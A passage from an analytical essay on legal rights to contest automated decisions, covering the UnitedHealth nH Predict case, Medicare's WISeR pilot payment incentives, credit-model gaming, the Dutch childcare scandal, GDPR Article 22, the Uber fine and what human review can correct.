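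The case shows how much it matters which legal grounds people can use to challenge a decision. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them. He let claims for breach of contract continue because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that software took over work that UnitedHealth had promised people would do. The accuracy of the software's predictions wouldn't by itself decide that claim either way.

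The March 2026 order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence about the software's objective that few people contesting a decision get. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about the goals of nH Predict, its expected benefits, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions. It also has to provide its projected savings on this kind of care and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegations but could have other causes.

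UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the software's source code, data, rules or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court decided that these weren't relevant to whether the company broke its contracts. This seems right for the claims that survived, but it means the case may end without anyone outside the company testing the predictions.

The lawsuit is moving slowly. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for arguing whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a class. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The March order left the central question, whether nH Predict decides coverage, for later.

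### Paying contractors for denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer treatments. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for treatments that CMS considers vulnerable to waste and fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implants that stimulate nerves. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage unnecessary treatment, so some denials under the pilot should be correct.

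The pay formula comes very close to the agency example. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor earns money when it turns down a request, and the payment is

0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q.

Here B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in the area has the treatment. The term d is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Including it keeps contractors from being paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier q is 1 for a contractor with a good quality score, 0.95 for a middling one and 0.9 for a poor one.

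If B is $2,000 and d is 10%, a contractor with a good score earns $450 for a denial, and one with the worst possible score earns $405. The guide provides no equivalent payment for approving a request.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times, and the contractor bears the cost of each new review but gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment. It loses that payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the denied claim succeeds on appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor that performs badly or withhold its payment.

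The rules on resubmission give a contractor no reason to deny the same request twice. They do less to discourage a wrong first denial, because the contractor keeps the money if the doctor gives up. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 100 requests, keeps $450 for each denial that stands, and spends $50 reviewing each resubmission. If doctors successfully resubmit 50, the contractor keeps $22,500 from the other 50 and spends $2,500 on reviews, for a net gain of $20,000. It breaks even only if doctors successfully resubmit 90. Below that number, only the audits and the threat of removal give the contractor an incentive to be accurate.

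A formal appeal is also difficult, because the right to appeal applies only to a denied claim, and a doctor can't submit a claim until she has provided the treatment. After an unsuccessful request, she would have to treat the patient, have the claim denied, and then appeal in the hope of getting paid. Many doctors will understandably prefer to resubmit the request or give up.

The early evidence is worrying but incomplete. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) reports widespread delays and denials, and complaints that patients were harmed, drawing on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. According to EFF, two contractors failed in January to answer a significant number of requests within 72 hours. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service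 use amid public backlash* reports that CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct problems within three months.

HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, quotes CMS's own actuary in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. In the released records, the actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The article also describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran with severe back pain who couldn't walk. A contractor denied his injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four. Under a payment rule based only on the final decision, his case would count as a success.

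The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, visits fell by 15.0% for steroid injections in the spine and by 19.5% for the other treatments, relative to the rest of the country. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether patients had missed wasteful or necessary care. The pay formula doesn't distinguish between the two either, unless someone challenges the denial or an audit catches it.

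CMS exempts doctors from the process if they make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved. But National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) notes that contractors in Texas initially approved only 62% of requests, so few doctors there may qualify soon. At the end of June 2026, neither lawsuits nor proposals in Congress had stopped the pilot.

### Gaming and secrecy

Operators have a reason to discourage appeals because handling them costs money. They have a more respectable reason to withhold the information people need to appeal, since people could also use it to game the system. Wang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, includes a question about whether defendants agree that some people "must be treated roughly", and defendants can easily guess the favourable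 answer. Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement because they expect software to screen them.

Suppose the lender's model favours people who use little of their available credit. An applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.76 takes out a store card and never uses it. Her available credit goes up and her score rises to 0.81, but she is no more likely to repay. The lender approves her, at an expected loss of $200.

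Gaming also hurts honest applicants. If half of the people who score 0.81 have done this, the group's true average is 0.785, and the lender loses an average of $75 on each loan to them. A lender that notices will stop approving people at 0.81, including the half who earned the score, whose loans would have made the lender an average of $50 each. So secrecy can protect some affected people as well as the operator.

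But this argument covers only some of the things an applicant might do once she knows how the model works.

| What the applicant does | Does her score rise? | Is she likelier to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a store card and never uses it | Yes | No |
| Overstates her income | Only if the lender doesn't check | No |
| Pays off part of a debt | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to hide last year's missed payments | No, because her other lenders reported them | No |

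The lender should be pleased if disclosure leads people to pay off their debts. Wang and colleagues accept that adapting to a system is natural and isn't always an attempt to trick it. The lender can deal with false income claims by checking payslips. Only the store card gives it a good reason for secrecy, and even there it could drop the feature or give it less weight, with some loss of accuracy.

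Secrecy also fails to prevent a good deal of gaming. Wang and colleagues point out that people with the knowledge and access to manipulate a system have an advantage over everyone else. An applicant who can pay a credit adviser may hear about the store card anyway. Publishing the feature would remove her advantage, but more people would use the trick.

The risk of gaming depends largely on what the operator discloses and when. Someone planning to game a lender's system wants to know the features and their weights before she applies. Someone contesting a refusal mainly needs to see, after the decision, her own record and what counted against her. If the record wrongly lists a debt, showing her that entry reveals almost nothing that would help anyone game the system. Where answers could reveal more, a limit such as Huang and Grote's on questions restricts people much less than refusing to answer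 at all.

Disclosing the target is usually safer still. An applicant who learns that the lender predicts repayment can do little with that information except repay her debts. But people can sometimes influence the target in harmful ways. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys according to how long each patient would live after a transplant. This would have favored younger patients, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their kidneys and delay the need for a transplant, which was one reason the proposal failed. Concealing the target would still have been a poor solution, because doctors and patients had good reason to object to the target.

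### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, because some of the people under investigation are trying to deceive the operator. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how far operators can take secrecy. Wang and colleagues use the scandal as their main example of a system that failed because people couldn't contest its decisions. By their account, the Netherlands introduced an algorithm in 2013 to detect welfare fraud, and 30,000 parents were falsely accused. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and some parents ended up with enormous debts. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

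Official inquiries suggest that the algorithm was only part of the problem. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority, which ran the scheme, had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in its model for selecting claims to check. A parliamentary committee reported later that year that the scheme's administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised an all-or-nothing approach to repayment, under which a parent who had received €8,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of childcare costs could owe all €8,000.

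Parents could go to court, but for years the administrative courts upheld this approach, although the committee concluded that the law hadn't required it. The country's highest court for such cases changed its position in October 2019. Until then, a parent who proved that the algorithm had unfairly selected her for a check could still have owed the full amount, because the all-or-nothing rule determined what she owed.

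The risk of gaming is a reason to keep secret how a tax authority selects people for checks, but it is little reason to withhold what the authority thinks a particular person did wrong. If the authority publishes the features that trigger a check, fraudsters may learn to avoid them. Telling a parent which payment it thinks is missing helps fraudsters very little, and an honest parent can't defend herself without that information. Keeping the triggers secret also makes problems with them harder to find. No parent could have discovered from her own file that the model used nationality, and it took a regulator with the power to demand the tax authority's records to find out.

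## Legal rights to contest a decision and obtain human review

People affected by an automated decision have weaker legal powers than a regulator. In many places they can correct their data, ask how the software reached the decision, or have a person reconsider it.

Most of these rights are procedural, meaning they determine whether somebody has to look at a complaint but let the operator decide what counts as a good one. A loan applicant with a 0.76 probability of repaying could exercise every right she has and still be refused if the reviewer applies the lender's threshold of 0.80. The main exception is public law, which can require officials to consider factors that a system's objective leaves out.

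### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An operator can leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view, and demand that someone at the operator intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

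If the lender operates in the EU and relies on the first or last of these exceptions, a refused applicant can demand a review. She also has a right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data corrected. She can tell the reviewer that the model misjudges her, that 0.80 is too strict, or that the lender should take account of need. But Article 22 doesn't specify which of these points the reviewer has to accept. If he listens to her and replies that the lender only approves people above 0.80, it is hard to see which part of Article 22 he has broken.

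Her position is much stronger if no exception applies. The refusal is then unlawful because software made it, even if the score was accurate. Of the five things an applicant might object to, Article 22 itself sets a standard for only one, the use of automation.

Article 22 also gives applicants no right to contest a loan decision that an officer genuinely makes with the help of a score, because software hasn't decided alone. A lender can therefore avoid the duty to hear appeals by involving a person before the decision is made. Whether this leaves applicants worse off depends on how well that person judges their applications.

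In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case involved a woman whose lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, companies might have found another way around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The woman would also have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making the decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

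The court didn't say exactly how much a lender has to rely on a score. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a poor score clearly draws strongly on it, but it's less clear whether one that weighs the score against several other factors does.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences. The leading case concerned a €10-a-month phone contract. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer because of a negative automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet.

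In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

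An explanation of that kind is a counterfactual, which is good at revealing factual errors but much worse at showing that a model is mistaken. The ruling doesn't expressly require companies to disclose their thresholds or targets, but the principles a lender applies would naturally include "we predict whether you will fall three months behind, and refuse anyone below 0.80." An applicant who knew this could at least object to the target or the threshold. It is unclear whether courts will read the ruling so broadly.

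Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrets don't completely override the customer's right. CDBF explains that a company can't use business secrecy to withhold information from a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A judge may therefore see information that the customer can't.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is working on more detailed guidance about the right to an explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the regulator opened a consultation in April 2026 on a 31-page draft, which covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and the limits that trade secrets place on disclosure. That boundary could matter a great deal to the loan applicant, because she might learn from a general explanation that the model uses income but need a specific one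 to find out that the lender has the wrong income for her.

A few days earlier, the regulator had published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Clearer guidance won't help people who never ask for an explanation.

### The Uber decision

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerns drivers who lost their income when software deactivated their accounts. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored how drivers drove and how customers rated them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip they didn't intend to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension. The Dutch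 regulator found that software permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

The case took six years to reach this stage. French drivers, 171 in total, complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which submitted the complaint in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch regulator led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it worked with CNIL throughout.

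The same complaint had already led the Dutch regulator to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber another €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator imposed this fine because Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and hadn't told them enough about how it did so.

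Article 22 applied because the decisions met both of its conditions. They significantly affected drivers, who can't accept trips while their accounts are blocked. And according to CNIL, people played no part in the decisions. Deputy chair Monique Verdier said that a human being should have looked at them first.

Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* describes the finding slightly differently. It says that Uber was able to have people review deactivations, but that the regulator held that a review must be able to change the outcome and that Uber's could not. The difference matters to other companies because many have some kind of review they could point to. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* notes that the regulator had not yet published its full decision and didn't say in its announcement whether Uber had relied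 on any of the exceptions.

The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, so the regulator could have fined Uber up to about €1.78 billion. The actual fine is around 1.9% of turnover.

Uber disputes the facts, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers it suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has stopped the conduct the regulator objected to. It has also appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October 2026. It is contesting the two earlier fines too.

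The decision establishes much less about how Uber judges its drivers than the size of the fine suggests. The published reasoning doesn't depend on whether customer ratings measure a driver's work fairly, or on how low a rating should be before a driver loses her account. For example, a platform might remove drivers who average below 4.5 stars, and a driver at 4.4 might explain that she works near a stadium, where passengers blame her for the traffic. Involving a person before the platform removes her might save her account, because that person could understand the explanation. But a person who understood it and still thought that only ratings matter could remove her without breaking the rule that Uber broke.

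The fine won't compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. The founder of PersonalData.io, a group that helped them obtain information about the decisions, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action. In another collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues in papers published by Rechtspraak that Uber also violates Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. If a court agrees, Uber could hardly comply by asking an employee to consider every trip, so it might have to change how the systems work.

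### European rules that are changing

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which operators may automate decisions. An operator could use software alone even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal was still pending in August 2026.

The Commission's proposal would change the contract exception most. At present, a loan applicant can argue that automation isn't necessary for the contract because loan officers could do the same work. This argument would fail under the proposal, but the applicant would keep her rights to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under these rules, Uber might have found it easier to justify using software, but it would still have needed to offer drivers a proper review and tell them about the system.

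Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of the gap in the GDPR's Article 22 by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, public benefits and creditworthiness. It applies to harmful decisions based on the system's output, even if a human, such as a loan officer, made the final choice. But it doesn't require the operator to reconsider the decision.

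The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to document the objective. Under Annex IV, their technical documentation must include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. Few legal texts refer to the objective so directly. The documentation would be very useful to the loan applicant because it might confirm, for example, that the lender's objective gives no weight to need.

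The applicant has no right to see the documentation, however. The maker keeps it for regulators, who can demand it. Under Article 86 she gets her explanation from the lender, which may not have the documentation either if it bought its model. She could ask a regulator to examine the documentation, or hope that the "main elements of the decision" are read to include the objective. That reading seems possible, since a refusal at 0.76 is hard to explain without mentioning what the number predicts and why it was too low.

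The duties for Annex III systems have been postponed until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. It is less clear whether the postponement also delays Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but applies only to high-risk systems.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), should give people who work through apps stronger protection sooner. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 requires the platform to give reasons, and generally to answer a request for review within two weeks. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

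Parts of the directive apply to the automated system as well as to individual decisions. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains that platforms have to evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement on gig workers, platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. A driver who thinks ratings measure her work poorly can therefore raise this through her representatives, though the platform doesn't have to agree with them.

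Most workers can't yet rely on these rules. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Some others already had laws covering parts of it. In countries that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The Commission can sue those governments, but that may take years.

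### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an operator can justify an automated decision on the basis of its legitimate interests. It no longer needs a contract, consent or legal authority, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It still has to inform people about automated decisions and let them contest the results, including through human review.

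The Act makes it harder to object to automation itself. The applicant at 0.76 may not lose much, since she could also demand no more than a review from a European lender with a valid exception. The law firm Mills & Reeve doubts that Uber's process would have been lawful in Britain either.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but for decades lenders there have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can learn the specific reasons for a refusal, and the lender can't just say that her score was too low. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute errors in her credit report, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

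These laws work well for someone whose file contains an incorrect debt. She learns that her debts counted against her, gets her report, and has the entry corrected. But the lender doesn't have to ask a person to reconsider the application or justify its threshold. The applicant at 0.76 with an accurate file might learn that her income is too low for the loan she wants, and because that is true, she would have nothing to dispute.

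California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that apply from January 2027. They cover businesses that use software to replace human decisions about things like jobs, housing, healthcare and loans. People will be able to ask what the software is for and how it reached a result. In some cases they will also be able to opt out of automated decisions, but a business can instead choose to let them appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision.

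These rules restrict lenders less than the list of decisions suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of the information a bank has about an applicant.

Americans may have a legal right to appeal a decision but no way to use it. California's Proposition 22 requires ride-hailing companies to let drivers appeal if they lose their accounts. Wallace (2026) reports in *USA* that Rideshare Drivers United, an organisation of about 20,000 app-based workers, alleges in an April 2026 lawsuit that Uber has ignored this requirement and that drivers don't find out why they lost their accounts. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

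New York City went further than requiring an appeal. Its law generally prohibits ride-hailing companies from deactivating drivers without just cause and advance notice. The company doesn't set the standard for just cause, so a driver rated 4.4 stars could argue that a slightly low rating isn't a good enough reason to end her livelihood. She would be contesting the threshold, and perhaps the use of ratings at all. But Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (2026) reports that in July a federal judge blocked the law for now, finding that the companies would probably succeed in showing that it substantially impairs their contracts with drivers.

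### What counts as human involvement

Many of these rights apply only if no person took part in the decision, so operators have a reason to claim that someone did. Regulators and courts have responded by defining what a person must do to count as having taken part.

European regulators expect reviewers to examine the data behind a decision and to have the authority and competence to change it. According to National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval of the software's recommendation would probably not be enough. Courts have taken a similar view. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that the human involvement Uber described in deactivating several drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. The Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must use their authority when a case calls for it. The EU directive on platform work requires overseers to have training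 and the right to override automated decisions.

The British Act does not fully define "meaningful human involvement". Anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automatic evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

California's definition is the most precise. The person making the decision has to:

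1. know how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision;
2. review that output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that review.

Suppose a lender subject to these rules asks a loan officer to review everyone its model would refuse. If she must refuse anyone with a score below 0.80 whatever else she learns, she has no authority to change the decision, and it counts as automated. The lender can easily fix this by letting her approve anyone she thinks has a chance of repaying above 0.80. She could then take account of an applicant's contract for a better-paid job, for example.

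But the same officer could ignore a letter about the applicant's urgent need for money. She has to review information relevant to the decision, and the lender has decided that only repayment is relevant. The definition would work as intended, because a competent person with real authority would have considered the case, but the objective would still determine what she looked for. A stricter definition that required better training or more time for each case wouldn't change this.

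### Relevant considerations and public bodies

A public body has less freedom to decide what is relevant. In English law, a court can overturn an official's decision if the official ignored something the statute required them to consider, or relied on something irrelevant. *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968) established that a minister must use a power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that created it.

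Suppose a statute sets up a public loan scheme and requires officials to consider both hardship and the likelihood of repayment. The agency in charge buys the commercial lender's model and refuses an applicant in serious hardship because her score is 0.76. Her file is accurate and the agency applied the threshold correctly, but she can still win a challenge because the officials never considered hardship. She doesn't have to persuade anyone that the agency ought to consider her need, since the legislature has already decided that it should.

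Her argument is weaker once the agency has given hardship some weight. *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995) confirmed that courts decide which considerations are relevant but leave their weight to the decision maker, unless the result is irrational. If the agency values meeting a serious need at $300, the threshold for people in need falls to 0.74, and the applicant gets her loan. If it chooses $100, the threshold falls only to 0.78, and she doesn't. A court can require the agency to include need in its objective, but it would be unlikely to find $100 irrational just because $300 would be kinder.

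A second doctrine prohibits officials from binding their own discretion. They may adopt a policy so that they treat similar people alike, but they can't refuse to consider exceptions. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), concerned a threshold. A government department refused to give investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided that the department was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and ruled against British Oxygen because the department had listened to it.

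An agency would probably break the rule if it programmed its software to refuse everyone who scores below 0.80 and gave no one the power to make exceptions, but not if an open-minded reviewer had that power. The rule therefore helps an applicant with unusual circumstances more than someone whose complaint thousands of others share, because the agency can consider a common complaint properly and still keep its policy.

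Sometimes a shared complaint succeeds on the ground that the policy is irrational. Universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, depends on how much a person earned in each monthly period. Some people with regular monthly pay received two salaries in one period and none in the next, because their employer paid them early when payday fell on a weekend. The software then treated their income as having doubled and then fallen to zero. Four single mothers challenged this, and in *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the government's failure to make an exception for such cases was irrational. The earnings figures were correct and the software had followed the regulations, but the court could still rule for the mothers because it asked whether any reasonable minister would have left the problem in place.

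England's 2020 A-level grades might have led a court to decide whether a grading system's objective was consistent with the regulator's statutory one. Ofqual has a statutory objective of ensuring that qualifications give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding. A pupil who failed because of her school's past results could have argued that her grade did not reliably indicate what she knew and could do. Ofqual could have replied that it also had to maintain standards and follow the education secretary's direction. The government abandoned the calculated grades before a court had to decide.

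The US Supreme Court applied a comparable principle to federal agencies in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). It held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, or entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem. A target that leaves out something the statute mentions would be vulnerable to challenge on the second ground.

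Landau and colleagues apply the same idea to software in *Challenging the Machine* (2024), which discusses how people can contest decisions by American government systems. They recommend that automated criteria not displace those in the statute, which can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a pretrial tool's prediction of missed court appointments can gradually replace the legal question of whether a defendant will flee, because the tool's score is the only number the judge has.

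The recommendation is easier to follow when a statute lists its criteria than when it tells officials to do what is "reasonable" or "appropriate", because any measurable target will be narrower than a standard like that. An agency could still follow the recommendation by using the prediction for one criterion and having officials consider the others. This gives up some of the savings from automation, but an agency has no right to save money by dropping a criterion the legislature chose.

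These doctrines have practical limits. In England, a person has to apply to court promptly and normally within three months, which is a short time to find out what a model optimises. If she wins, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency, which can lawfully refuse her again if it considers her hardship properly this time.

### What private operators escape

The table shows which of the five objections each right supports. "Open" means the person can raise the objection in a review, but the law allows the operator to reject it.

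| Right | Facts | Model | Threshold | Objective | Use of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting data (GDPR Article 16) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Contesting an automated decision (GDPR Article 22) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Yes, if no exception applies |
| Explanations (GDPR Article 15, AI Act Article 86) | Information only | Information only | Perhaps information | Perhaps information | Information only |
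| Platform Work Directive, where in force | Open | Open | Open | Open | Yes, for suspending or closing accounts |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Open | Open | Open | Open | Only in limited cases |
| US credit laws | Yes, for credit reports | No | No | No | No |
| California's rules from January 2027 | Open, if the business offers appeals | Open, if the business offers appeals | Open, if the business offers appeals | Open, if the business offers appeals | Yes, with exceptions |
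| English public law | Yes, for serious errors | If using it is irrational | If it allows no exceptions | If it conflicts with the statute | If the statute requires an official to decide |

Only the last row contains a clear legal standard for the objective, and that standard doesn't apply to an ordinary commercial lender. No statute requires the lender to consider hardship, and it can refuse to make exceptions without giving a reason for the policy. It also doesn't have to show that its threshold serves any purpose other than the lender's own.

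A private operator still has to obey discrimination law, which can apply to a target or threshold that disadvantages a protected group. It also has to keep its promises. The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on the company's written statements that clinical staff would make decisions about their care, and a lender that promised to consider each applicant's circumstances could face a similar claim.

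In England, a contract can impose a standard close to the public-law one. The Supreme Court held in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) that an employer with the power to make a decision under a contract had to make it rationally, which included taking relevant matters into account. A driver with a contract might use this argument if the platform closed her account over a 4.4 rating and refused to hear about the stadium. The loan applicant has no contract on which to base this argument, because the lender turned her down.

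## What human review can and cannot correct

A right to human review entitles a refused loan applicant to a reviewer, but how much this helps her depends on the lender's instructions to that reviewer. "Human review" can mean three different tasks, and an operator that offers only the least demanding one can still truthfully say that a person reviews its decisions.

### Three tasks called review

A reviewer may check only that the system ran correctly. For the applicant with a 0.76 probability of repaying, the reviewer would confirm that the lender copied her income accurately from her payslip and that 0.76 is below the threshold.

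The lender could instead ask the reviewer to apply its objective again, using his own judgment. He would still ask whether the applicant's chance of repaying is above 0.80, but he could consider facts the model didn't have, such as her contract for a better-paid job.

The most demanding task a reviewer can be given is to decide the loan application from scratch, based on what the loans are for. Only a reviewer with this task can consider the applicant's need for the money, and only if the purpose of the loans includes meeting need, as it would in a public hardship scheme.

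| What the applicant shows | Checking the system | Applying the objective again | Deciding by the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender copied her income wrongly | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| She has a contract for a better-paid job | No | Can help | Can help |
| She urgently needs the money | No | No | Can help, if the purpose includes need |

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that Australian administrative law makes a similar distinction for human decisions. In a merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision-making process was lawful, and if it wasn't, the court can order the original decision maker to decide again. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether a review by an algorithm would simply produce the same decision. If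 the lender reran the same model on the same data, it would get the same decision, so the rerun could only check that the system ran correctly.

Statistics about appeals rarely separate the reasons decisions are reversed. The high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage, for example, could reflect corrected clerical mistakes, new medical records or reviewers' broader view of what patients needed.

### What a reviewer needs

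A reviewer who has only the file the model used is unlikely to do better than the model, which has learned from thousands of past loans. To do better, the reviewer needs new evidence and enough time to read it. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues that human judgment is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases, but a score near the threshold doesn't by itself give the reviewer an advantage.

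Human reviewers also need the authority to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out several conditions for real oversight. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases in which it was wrong. When they decide, they should be able to see how confident the system was and what drove its output. Overriding it also shouldn't damage their careers, which could easily happen if their employer judges them by how many cases they finish.

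A measure that rewards agreement with the system is worse still. Suppose the lender expects its reviewers to agree with the model in at least 95% of cases. If 10 of the next 100 refused applicants bring evidence that takes them above the 0.80 needed to qualify, a reviewer who approves all 10 agrees with the model only 90% of the time, and would have to refuse five of them to meet the target.

Requiring the reviewer to disagree at a minimum rate would cause the opposite problem. If he had to overturn at least 5% of 100 refusals and only two of the applicants had good evidence, he would have to approve three people who didn't qualify. The lender would learn more by mixing some files with known mistakes and some known to be correct into his work, and counting how often he gets each kind right.

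Even without a target, a loan reviewer has a reason to uphold refusals. His manager will see the loss if he approves an applicant who then defaults, but nobody will find out if he upholds the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

It is also hard to keep reviewers independent of the first decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes promising research in which people made better final decisions when they were asked to make a preliminary one before seeing an algorithm's suggestion. But reviewers who handle appeals know that the operator has already refused the applicant. The lender could disguise this by mixing refused and approved applications and removing the scores, though it would have to pay for the extra reviews.

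### Deference and harmful overrides

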